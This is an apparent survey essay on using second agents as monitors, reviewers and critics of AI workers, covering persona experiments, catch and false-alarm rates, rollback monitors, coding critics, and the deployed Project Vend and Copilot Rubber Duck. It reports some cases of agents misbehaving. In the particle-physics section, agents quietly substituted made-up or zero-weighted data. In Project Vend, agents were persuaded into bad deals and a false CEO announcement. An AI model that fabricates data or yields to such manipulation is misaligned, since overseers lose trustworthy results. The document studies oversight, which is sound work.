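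Later results are more mixed. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert personas often helped or made no difference, but sometimes did harm. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. Instructions meant to prevent this worked for the most capable models but often failed for smaller ones. A moderator with a name and a life story may therefore do slightly worse than one without.

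*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, using 38 roles in six domains. Answers given with roles showed more expertise but were less clear. The roles worked best on requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology. The study concludes that personas mainly reshape answers and don't broadly improve capability. Sounding expert could be a drawback in a moderator, because a worker (or a human) may trust its objections more.

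These experiments tested models that answered questions. An expert identity could affect a reviewer differently, because a reviewer has to find a fault in another agent's answer.

### Beyond Symmetric Agents

The most thorough recent test of different characters is by Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They ran more than 5,500 debates and control runs with 23 openly available models of 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, most of them small. They chose small models partly because these still make enough mistakes on standard tests for an improvement to show.

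The researchers wrote 100 personas, 50 moderate and 50 extreme, and drew every team in the reported experiments from the extreme set. The extreme personas include a Zen master who speaks in riddles, a Soviet-era bureaucrat, an industrial safety inspector and a sceptic who always argues against the majority. All the agents in a persona team ran on the same model.

To pick the most different personas for a given model, the researchers had that model process each description and averaged its internal activations into a list of numbers. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For three personas with pairwise similarities $a$, $b$ and $c$, the diversity score is the determinant of the similarity matrix:

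$$D = 1 + 2abc - a^2 - b^2 - c^2$$

$D$ is 0.028 if all three similarities are 0.9, 0.5 if they are all 0.5, and 1 if the three personas are unrelated. The researchers calculated $D$ for all 19,600 possible trios and used the trio with the highest value.

Each debate had three agents and three rounds and ended in a majority vote. A debate therefore produced nine answers, so the control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives averages over the 23 models.

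| Task | One answer | Debate without personas | Debate with the most different personas | Nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| School word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 88.5% | 91.0% |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense multiple choice | 72.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% | 80.6% |
| Biographies, share of checkable claims supported | 54.6% | 55.6% | 51.8% | 64.6% |

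The nine answers did at least as well as plain debate on most tasks, and the small exceptions could be due to chance. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens. (There was no vote on the biographies. The researchers pooled the claims from all nine, which accounts for part of that column's large lead.)

Personas made debate worse, especially on the common-sense questions, where scores fell by an average of 4.4 points and 19 of the 23 models did worse with personas than without. One model, Ministral-3-8B, fell from 72% to 39%. Excluding it reduces the average loss to about 3.1 points.

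Ferreira and colleagues tested whether this happened because the agents were too different, since a Zen master who speaks in riddles, for example, is hard to argue with. They built 11 teams for each model, ranging from the most similar personas to the most different. The teams with the most similar personas did worst, scoring 4.3 points below plain debate on word problems, 4.2 on academic questions and 7.3 on common-sense questions. The teams with the most different personas scored 2.7, 1.3 and 4.4 points below it. The researchers conclude that having any persona lowers accuracy, and that making the personas more different recovers a little of the loss.

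The comparison is flawed because the persona agents ran at a fixed temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), while the agents without personas used a range of mostly lower ones. In a separate test with voting, the same change in temperature moved average accuracy by less than half a point, so temperature probably explains little of the loss, though that test did not involve debate.

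In the ladder experiment, making the personas more different did not make the agents' first answers disagree more often. If different characters gave a model access to different knowledge, the most different trio should have produced more varied answers. The result fits the view that a model playing an auditor has the same knowledge gaps as the model it audits.

Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. Yet across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored about one point lower than a vote over the same models' independent answers. A team's accuracy depended on how good its members were, and mixing model families did not improve it further.

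It is uncertain how far this applies to a moderator, because the personas were deliberately odd and had little to do with the tasks, and all the agents were equals. The loss from personas was also smaller in more capable models. With Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in the study, the persona team beat the vote by four points on academic questions and two on common-sense questions. These results only weakly suggest that large models handle personas better, since they come from one model and 100 questions per task.

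### Self-review and review by others in the abstention study

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested reviewers more directly while studying when a model should decline to answer. The models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

A model answered a question, received several reviews of its answer, and used them to decide whether to give the answer or withhold it. In one condition, other models wrote the reviews. In the other, the same model wrote three short passages of relevant knowledge, one factual, one common-sense and one mathematical, and reviewed the answer once with each passage in view. Pavlíček and colleagues describe this as "another persona", but the prompts are closer to an expert identity with a task attached, and they don't assign a temperament.

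The table shows how often the decision to give or withhold the answer was correct.

| Worker | Reviews by | Academic questions | Linked-fact puzzles | Common-sense questions | Propaganda techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Itself | 56.4% | 31.3% | 60.1% | 68.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Other models | 71.2% | 76.1% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B | Itself | 55.0% | 64.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
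| LLaMA2-70B | Other models | 67.6% | 63.6% | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Itself | 72.6% | 64.6% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Other models | 66.0% | 50.9% | 67.6% | 64.7% |

Other models usually reviewed the two weaker models' answers better than those models did themselves. ChatGPT usually reviewed its own answers better than other models did, though all three models had an exception or a near tie. The largest gap, on Mistral's puzzle answers, is misleading because Mistral got only about 10% of the puzzles right. A reviewer that rejected every answer would have scored about 90%.

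Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a reviewer spots real errors or objects to everything. The published scores for the academic questions are detailed enough to estimate catch and false alarm rates, if each withheld answer counts as a flag.

| Worker | Catch rate, own reviews | Catch rate, others' reviews | False alarm rate, own reviews | False alarm rate, others' reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
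| Mistral-7B | 65% | 65% | 52% | 22% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 37% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 65% | 52% | 24% | 28% |

For Mistral, changing the reviewers more than halved the false alarms without lowering the catch rate. For LLaMA, both rates improved, and for ChatGPT, both got worse. The reviewers differed in how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones, probably because some were stronger models than others. If each worker's reviewers were the other two models in the study, Mistral had stronger reviewers and ChatGPT had weaker ones.

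### Opponents who have to disagree

Another way to create disagreement is to assign agents opposing sides. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023), agents argue their sides of a question before a judge, which keeps them from agreeing too early.

An agent that must always object has a catch rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. Its objections therefore don't indicate whether an answer is wrong, and any benefit has to come from its arguments and the judge's ability to assess them. Of the three forms of debate that Li and colleagues compared, the one with an assigned opponent scored lowest on text questions.

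Staged disagreement can also lead judges to wrong verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues describe DebateCV, a fact-checking system in which two debaters argue opposing sides before a moderator. Without special training, the moderator tended to return neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive. Training it on synthetic debates corrected this.

### Does a sceptical moderator catch more errors?

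A sceptical moderator objects on weaker grounds, so it should catch more errors and raise more false alarms. Signal detection theory, developed for studying human perception, separates this readiness to object from the ability to tell right from wrong. It uses two quantities:

$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\right]$$

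The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means the reviewer discriminates better, and a lower $c$ means it objects more readily.

A reviewer with a $d'$ of 1.5 catches 77% of errors and flags 23% of right answers when $c$ is 0. If a sceptical instruction lowers $c$ to −0.5 and changes nothing else, the reviewer catches 89% of errors and flags 40% of right answers. With the repair and spoilage rates from the first example in "When a second check raises accuracy", the neutral reviewer would leave the accuracy of a worker that is right 80% of the time roughly unchanged, while the sceptical one would lower it by about five percentage points. With a worker that is right only 40% of the time, the sceptical reviewer would do slightly better than the neutral one.

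No published experiment seems to give a moderator a sceptical persona and report both rates. The nearest evidence is a preliminary test in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), which measured how often models reported an error in mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct. Telling Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to be strict raised its false alarm rate by 12.3 percentage points. Telling models to be lenient lowered the rate by 13.9 points for Ministral-3-14B and 4.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B. Two Gemma models barely responded to either instruction, so assigning a temperament may have no effect on some models.

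The preliminary test measured only false alarms. The main experiment measured both rates, but it changed the reviewer's conversation history rather than its character. Before each task, the conversation already contained a review and repair that the model had done on a different problem.

| Reviewer | Catch rate without the earlier repair | Catch rate with it | False alarm rate without it | False alarm rate with it |
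|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% | 90.5% | 18.5% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% | 88.5% | 23.2% | 19.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% | 95.7% | 69.1% | 62.6% |

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate both fell in all three models. Across five wordings of the instructions, $c$ always moved towards leniency. The researchers detected no reliable change in $d'$, although their test was less sensitive to changes in $d'$ than in $c$. False alarms fell by several times as much as catches, so leniency was an improvement here. These reviewers already caught over 90% of errors, and a more sceptical character would probably have raised false alarms more than catches.

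Letting the two Qwen models reason before giving a verdict had a much larger effect, lowering their false alarm rates from 18.5% and 23.2% to about 6%.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also measured both rates. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The models' instructions combined all three kinds of character. Each model was told to act as an independent quality-control reviewer, warned that the assistant sometimes made mistakes, and required to verify claims against the evidence.

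The researchers varied how much checking the assistant claimed to have done. As its account went from nothing to a detailed list of checks, the reviewers' catch rate stayed above 99%, but their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. A longer account gave the reviewers more to doubt, and since they were already catching almost every error, the added suspicion led them to flag more correct work. The researchers calculated that the detailed account would be worth having only if a missed error were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

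The false alarm rate of one reviewer, Qwen3-next-80B, rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of two Claude Opus reviewers changed little. Qwen's confidence was about the same when it wrongly rejected an answer (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9), so a harness that acted only on confident verdicts would not have filtered out these wrong rejections.

### A temperament and a checklist

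The following invented instructions ask for the same review in different ways.

| Kind of instruction | Text |
|---|---|
| Temperament | "You are a sceptical reviewer and very hard to convince. Decide whether this answer is good enough." |
| Checklist | "List each factual claim in the answer. Beside it, copy the source sentence that supports or contradicts it, or write 'not found'. Reject the answer if a source contradicts a claim. If a claim is 'not found', ask for a source." |

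Suppose a worker reads a museum's website and reports that the museum opened in 1989 and is free on Sundays. The website confirms the year but offers free entry only on the first Sunday of each month. The sceptical reviewer may notice this error, but it may also question the year, or reject the answer as poorly supported without naming a fault, which gives the worker little guidance on what to fix. The checklist requires the reviewer to compare the claim about Sundays with the sentence that contradicts it.

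If the worker had got both facts right, the reviewer would have no reason to reject the answer under the checklist, but would still be pushed to find one under the first instruction. The harness can also check the copied sentences with ordinary code, as in the Tribunal.

The "not found" option addresses a mistake that Chen and colleagues observed. When no customer review confirmed that a restaurant met a requirement, some of their reviewers treated the requirement as unmet and rejected a correct recommendation. This mistake accounted for about half of the false alarms that remained after the researchers labelled each customer review with the restaurant it described. The labels prevented many others. For Qwen3-next-80B, they cut the false alarm rate from 96% to 65% in the condition with the most elaborate account.

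A short instruction can have a large effect on what a reviewer finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed scientific papers into which the researchers had inserted errors. When simply asked for a review, the models found only a small fraction of the errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found. Changing the authors' identities had almost no effect on the scores. A higher catch rate can come with more false alarms, so the doubling alone does not show that the reviews became more reliable.

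A checklist focuses the reviewer on the listed items, so the museum reviewer might miss that the user had asked about a different museum. It also doesn't prevent shared errors, since the same model may read "first Sunday" as "every Sunday" both when answering and when reviewing.

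## Experiments that interrupt agents during a task

If a moderator questions a finished answer, the worker can consider the objection and keep its answer, but a worker interrupted during a task has no finished answer to fall back on. The interruption may lead a worker that would have succeeded to switch to a worse approach, and the interrupted run doesn't show how the original approach would have turned out. Researchers therefore have to run the same tasks with and without interruptions and compare the success rates.

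Correcting an error during a task may also require undoing work that depends on it. Suppose a coding agent misreads a date format at step 7 and has written three functions around it by step 12. Telling the agent the right format doesn't repair the functions. Rolling the files back to step 7 removes them, along with anything useful the agent did in between.

### How early agents go wrong

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks by agents that combined seven models with three harnesses. In each run, annotators marked the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent never got back on course (median about step 12) and the first visible sign of trouble (median about step 16). A moderator that waits for a visible sign of trouble will therefore often intervene too late.

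The annotators identified the second point in hindsight. These agents did not recover on their own, but a moderator might have helped some of them do so. The models date from 2025, so current agents may go wrong at different steps.

Even a capable model has trouble spotting errors in time. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening steps of 600 runs, half of them failures, and judge whether each run was already past saving. It caught only 3.7% to 8.7% of the failures while they could still be saved. The question may have kept this figure low, because the correct answer for a run that can still be saved is "no".

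### The culprit-finding game

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tests interruptions in a game where two agents have to identify the culprit among ten suspects. One agent, the Accuser, is told what the culprit looks like but nothing about the suspects. The other, Intel, is told every suspect's clothes, mood and hobbies but not who the culprit is. The pair has 31 turns, in which the Accuser can ask Intel questions or end the game by naming a culprit. If Intel gives one wrong answer, the Accuser may rule out the real culprit and base all its later questions on that mistake.

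The monitoring works as follows:

1. Whenever an agent writes a suspect's number, the monitor records how the model spread its probability over the alternatives.
2. It calculates up to three statistics that describe this spread. The best known is entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is higher when the model is less certain. If the model gives one suspect 97% and three others 1% each, $H$ is about 0.17. If it divides its probability equally among three suspects, $H$ is about 1.10.
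3. A small classifier, trained on 210 other games, uses the highest values and the turn number to estimate the chance that the game will succeed.
4. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the harness restarts the game from the beginning. Each agent has its own classifier, which can trigger one restart, or two in some tests.

This monitor is not a language model or a second character. It does not interpret the messages or give advice, so the results do not show whether a second opinion is useful.

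The table shows the share of games in which the agents found the culprit, averaged over three or four runs of 180 games.

| Model | No restarts | Restart at random moments | Restart when the monitor fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 62.6% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.6% | 54.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 59.8% | 62.5% | 70.1% |

The random restarts are the main test of timing, and they helped little, as expected, since a restarted game should succeed about as often as any other. Extra turns don't explain the monitor's advantage either, because games with Qwen averaged 31.7 turns with the monitor and 34.3 with random restarts. However, the runs varied a lot, with Llama's four runs with the monitor ranging from 55.6% to 73.3%.

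The quality of the monitor mattered too. With Qwen, the classifier that had done worst on a separate set of games raised success only to 62.0%, about the same as random restarts. The second-best classifier reached 69.3%.

Success also depended on how much the harness undid. When it reset only the latest step of the agent that had triggered the alarm, the success rate was 56.6%, slightly below the 59.8% without intervention, probably because the false information was still in the conversation. Barbi and colleagues read 50 cases in which the monitor had fired and found false information in 48% of them. In another 16%, an agent kept asking about the same suspect, and they found no problem in 24%.

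In a second version of the game, all the agents can take the same actions, but each holds different clues. In this version, one restart raised success by 4.1 to 7.0 points, and a second restart brought no further improvement.

The paper's largest gains are 17.4 and 20 percentage points. The first comes from Llama playing the Accuser game with 14 suspects and up to two restarts per agent. The second comes from GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a stock of fish that collapses if they catch too many. The harness cannot return fish already caught, so it erases only the agents' latest discussion and has them hold it again. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the stock lasted all 12 rounds in 55% of games (11 of 20), compared with 35% (7 of 20) without the intervention. The margins of error are about 20 points either way, so the gain could be due to chance.

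Restarting everything is a strong remedy, but it suits games better than most work. It was possible here because the agents had only exchanged information, which the harness could erase.

### Discussions that drift

A discussion can also go wrong gradually. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied what they call problem drift, in which a group of agents moves from a better answer to a worse one. They score the group's answer $\hat{y}^{(r)}$ after each round $r$ against the correct answer $y$ and measure the change:

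$$\text{FOCUS}_r = P(\hat{y}^{(r)}, y) - P(\hat{y}^{(r-1)}, y)$$

$P$ is the score, from 0 to 1. A discussion has drifted if these changes add up to a loss, and has recovered if it later makes up the loss.

Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with different expert personas discussed each task for seven rounds and voted after every round. On six sets of knowledge and reasoning questions, 6.6% to 15.5% of discussions drifted at some point, and 18.5% to 45.4% of the drifting discussions recovered without help. Eight human experts examined 170 excerpts from drifting discussions. The problem they found most often, in 60 excerpts, was a lack of progress, which includes repetition and circular argument.

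A moderator doesn't have the correct answer, so the researchers tested a judge model that compared the group's answers from consecutive rounds. On MMLU-Pro questions, it caught half of the cases of drift and wrongly flagged only 8% of the cases without drift. But just 11% of its alarms were right, because drift was rare. These figures imply that it occurred in only about 2% of the cases judged. Any moderator that checks every step of a run that mostly goes well faces the same problem.

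After an alarm, the harness either redid the round or brought in a fourth agent to advise the others. Without intervention, 36 of 373 discussions drifted and did not recover. Redoing the round reduced this to about 28, and advice reduced it to 25, a fall of 30.6%. The difference between the two remedies is too small to show which is better. The count leaves out discussions that were wrong from the start and stayed wrong, so it does not measure the gain in accuracy.

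### When interruptions do more harm than good

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results, although its monitor predicted failure well. The monitor was a small Qwen model trained on earlier runs. Given one step from a failed run and one from a successful run, it rated the failed run as riskier about 94% of the time.

When the monitor predicted failure in the rollback condition, the harness undid the latest action and let the worker try again. In the other condition, it let the action stand and added a warning that the run would probably fail. The harness could intervene three times in a run of up to 15 actions.

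| Tasks | Worker | No interruptions | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 linked-fact questions | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| 100 linked-fact questions | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| 100 linked-fact questions | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| 30 general assistant tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| 30 general assistant tasks | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
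| 30 general assistant tasks | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| 202 simulated household chores | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| 202 simulated household chores | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| 202 simulated household chores | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Rollback usually did less harm than a warning, but it improved results only on household chores, where the workers nearly always failed anyway. MiniMax lost 26 points or more on the first two sets of tasks, so the effect of an interruption depends heavily on the worker.

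As with finished answers, interruptions help only if they rescue more failed tasks than they spoil successful ones. In a pilot with 50 household chores, Qwen succeeded on about 11% of tasks without interruptions. Interruptions rescued about 12% of its failures and spoiled about 56% of its successes. Because failures were much more common, this gave a net gain of nearly five points. At those rates, interruptions would stop helping once the worker succeeded on about 18% of tasks on its own. On all 202 chores, the gain was 2.8 points at best. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before switching on a moderator. A pilot on hard tasks produces few successes, though, so it gives only a rough estimate of how often interruptions spoil them.

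Better prediction of failures would have a limited benefit. The researchers estimated that if the harness interrupted only the runs that were going to fail, success on the linked-fact questions would rise by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would add 6.7 to 11.0 points, although no real moderator chooses perfectly.

### Does timing matter?

The same study compared several rules for when to roll back, using Qwen on the linked-fact questions.

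| When the harness interrupts | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the monitor would | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the monitor puts the risk of failure above 60% | 51.0% |
| When the monitor puts the risk of failure above 70% | 54.0% |

On these questions, a trained monitor did barely better than random interruptions at the same rate, and a simple rule against early interruptions did about as well as the monitor's best setting. All the observed harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs where the worker would otherwise have succeeded at once. A single rollback at the start often led the worker to abandon a correct answer and begin an unnecessary search, which set off more alarms.

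Barbi and colleagues saw something similar in their game. When the monitor fired in a game that later succeeded, it had usually fired early.

This may not contradict the advice to catch errors early, because the two sets of tasks differ. A worker can answer some linked-fact questions in one or two steps, so an interruption at step 1 may come when the run is nearly finished. *Failure as a Process* puts the typical decisive error at step 7, and at that point in a long coding task, the worker may have just begun to build on a mistake. The first few steps are probably a bad time to interrupt in either case, because the moderator has little to judge.

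*PAUSE* (2026) describes a system that does not need to detect failure. It intervenes once, at the coding agent's first edit to the source code, whether or not anything looks wrong. By then the agent has usually had a chance to explore the project but has not yet changed it, so there is little to undo.

### Redirecting coding agents

Another way to avoid undoing work is to check each action before it runs. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao et al.) describes HiSentinel, a small monitor trained to do this. It can allow the action, send it back with advice, or pause the run to ask a human. During training, a larger model judged past actions with knowledge of what happened next, and HiSentinel learned to reach similar judgements without that knowledge.

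On 50 bug-fixing tasks, a worker running on Qwen3-Coder solved 15 alone and 22 with HiSentinel. The researchers also rated each intervention and compared them with those of the same small model without HiSentinel's training.

| Monitor | Interventions | Beneficial | Tasks rescued | Tasks spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSentinel | 242 | 109 | 8 | 1 |
| Untrained, checks each action | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
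| Untrained, advises every five steps | 284 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The training clearly improved the advice, but the gain in solved tasks is less certain. When HiSentinel reused stored calculations from earlier steps, which should barely affect its decisions, the worker solved 18 tasks instead of 22.

Zhao and colleagues also found that missed errors did more harm than false alarms. With two versions of the monitor that raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors, the worker solved only 17 and 18 tasks. They suggest that a coding agent can sometimes recognise bad advice and carry on, whereas a bad action that the monitor misses goes ahead. The opposite happened with the linked-fact questions. Specific advice may be easier to assess than a bare warning, and this worker also had more failures to correct.

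Gandhi, Xie and colleagues ran a larger test in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), with 500 bug-fixing tasks and six workers. A critic model read the run every five or ten steps and gave general guidance without writing code. The table shows the share of tasks solved at whichever interval worked better, which slightly overstates the critics' benefit.

| Worker | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Trained Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
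|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 38.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | not reported |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | not reported |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | not reported |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | not reported |

The critics did not always help by breaking loops. With the trained critic, GPT-OSS-20B solved almost five times as many tasks as it did alone, but the share of runs in which it repeated the same command three times in a row fell only from 98.6% to 94.4%. With GLM-4.7-Flash, that share fell from 45% to 25%.

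Some of the benefit of a strong critic can come from the critic doing the worker's task. When Gandhi and colleagues let Opus give detailed instructions, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of tasks instead of 26.8%. In a sample of 50 tasks with advice every five steps, the worker copied more than 30% of its final code from Opus in 23 tasks, compared with one task when Opus gave only general guidance. *TokenEconomizer* prevents this by withholding the code and the task description from the model that writes its advice. The model must name the repeated pattern and propose a different next step in two to four sentences.

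### A supervisor for particle-physics analysis

In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) built a supervisor agent and a coder agent to analyse Higgs boson data. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro but had different instructions and different access to the task's state and memory. The supervisor received the user's request, tracked progress and instructed the coder, which wrote a program. If the program failed, the supervisor received the error message, the code and its earlier instruction, and wrote a new instruction. The main test allowed up to five such corrections.

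In 219 trials of each stage, the supervisor and coder together succeeded in 58% when preparing the data, 88% when separating signal from background, and 74% when sorting events into categories. These rates don't show how much the supervisor contributed, because there are no matching trials in which the coder handles its own error messages.

A supervisor that relies on error messages may miss some failures. Of the 93 failed trials in data preparation, 41 gave all the data a weight of zero and 15 used made-up data. A program can do either without producing an error message.

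The researchers also tested GPT-5, Claude 3.5, Qwen-3, gpt-oss-120b and other models. The GPT-5 and Gemini families did best on most steps, but every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro had only about ten trials per step. The comparison ranked models across the whole system and did not pair a supervisor from one family with a coder from another.

### Would a different model interrupt better?

These experiments show that interruptions can help or harm, depending on the worker agent, what triggers the interruption and what advice the moderator gives. They do not establish whether a different model makes a better moderator than the worker's own model.

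Vasudev and colleagues came closest to testing the worker's own model as an adviser. After each alarm, that model wrote a short explanation to replace the standard warning. On the linked-fact questions, the explanations raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved without interruptions. MiniMax's rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The researchers did not test explanations written by another model, so it is unknown whether those would have worked better.

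The coding studies used separate models as moderators, but these also differed from the workers in size, training or ability. Opus helped the two Qwen workers far more than the small Qwen critics did, but a much stronger model from any family would probably do so. The untrained Qwen3-4B critic raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score by 8.2 points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 3.6, so a critic from another family did not always help. With HiSentinel, a Qwen model, as moderator, Qwen3-Coder solved seven more tasks, Devstral five more and Claude Sonnet 4.6 three more. The test had 50 tasks and the workers differed in ability, so these gains are not evidence that moderators work better within their own family.

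Whether the moderator should be a different model from the worker may depend on the error. A fresh copy of the worker's model might be just as good at noticing that the worker has run the same test five times, because this takes no knowledge that the worker lacks. A different model is more useful when the error comes from the worker's training.

A fair test would interrupt the same worker at the same steps and give every moderator the same log and privileges. One moderator would run on the worker's model and another on an equally capable model from a different developer. A third condition would use a fixed message, to measure the effect of the interruption itself. Each task would need several runs, since a few tasks out of 50 can switch between success and failure by chance.

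## Reports from deployed systems

Companies use second agents in their products and in their own work. Unlike the experiments, their reports cover real customers and systems that run for months. But the companies usually changed several things at once, and they rarely report all four controls listed in "Experiments comparing self-review with review by another model".

### A chief executive for a small shop

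The closest real case of a moderator with its own character is the AI chief executive in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). In the project's first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message, Cash required its own approval as CEO for all financial decisions and banned selling any item at a margin below 50%. This gave Cash a nominal veto, but Anthropic does not describe any software that blocked decisions Cash had not approved.

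After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The fall in discounts therefore makes Cash look stricter than it was, because a discount gives up only part of the revenue from a sale, while a refund or credit gives up all of it. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have begun to make money despite having Cash as its CEO.

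These counts don't give a catch rate, because Anthropic did not sort the requests into those Cash should have refused and those it should have approved. In one case, though, both agents clearly missed a problem. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Cash cancelled the plan after another member of staff pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts.

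The agents shared this error, and Cash's authority did not prevent it. Information about this law was probably in the model's training data, so the error may not have come from a gap in its knowledge. An instruction to check every new kind of contract for legal problems might have prevented it.

The two agents also got into loops together. Staff sometimes found in the morning that Cash and Claudius had chatted all night and ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Each agent praised the other's last message, so neither had a reason to object, whereas in the loops described earlier the moderator keeps rejecting the worker's answers. The agent that should have ended the conversation was also taking part in it. Anthropic eventually solved the problem with more forceful instructions. A cap on messages between the agents would have ended these conversations regardless of the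 instructions.

In another incident, staff were voting on a name for the CEO, and Claudius accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how a whole part of the organisation had voted. It then announced that a man named Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO. The people running the project had to step in and give Cash the role, as planned. A moderator whose authority exists only in the worker's conversation can lose it in the same way if someone persuades the worker that another person is in charge.

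### What Project Vend can and cannot show

Anthropic attributes Cash's poor record to its sharing many of Claudius's blind spots, since both ran on the same model. Anthropic credits procedures with much of the shop's recovery. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before it replied. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates became longer, but both were more realistic. This procedure resembles the checklists in "Experiments that give the same model different characters", and it doesn't need a second agent.

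Anthropic was happier with another new agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise. Anthropic thinks Clothius worked well partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. But Clothius took over some of the work and did not check Claudius's decisions, so its success is not evidence that moderator agents work.

The onion contract fits the explanation about shared blind spots, but the project could not test that explanation. Anthropic reports no trial in which the CEO ran on another developer's model. A CEO running on one might have approved just as many requests. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from being trained to be helpful, and other developers train their models to be helpful too.

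It is also unclear how much difference Cash made. Over the two phases, the shop moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius received better instructions, a customer database, a web browser and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London. The staff also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Any of these changes could have reduced discounts or raised profits, and Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up throughout. It could have tested Cash's effect much better by running some locations with a CEO and others without one over the same weeks.

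### A reviewer from another model family

In *GitHub Copilot CLI combines model families for a second opinion*, GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, a reviewer for its command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI. The name comes from programmers' habit of explaining their code to a toy duck, which often helps them notice mistakes. At first, GPT-5.4 reviewed the work of Claude models. GitHub later made GPT-5.5 available as the reviewer and added a Claude reviewer for work done by GPT models.

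GitHub chose another family to reduce shared errors. Copilot may ask for a review at three checkpoints:

- after it drafts a plan, where GitHub expects the largest benefit because later work depends on the plan
- after it writes a complex piece of code
- after it writes tests but before it runs them

Copilot can also ask for a review when it is stuck in a loop, which GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes as a way to get an independent analysis instead of repeating a failed approach. The user can request a review at any time. Each review adds cost and delay, so Copilot usually doesn't request one for small changes.

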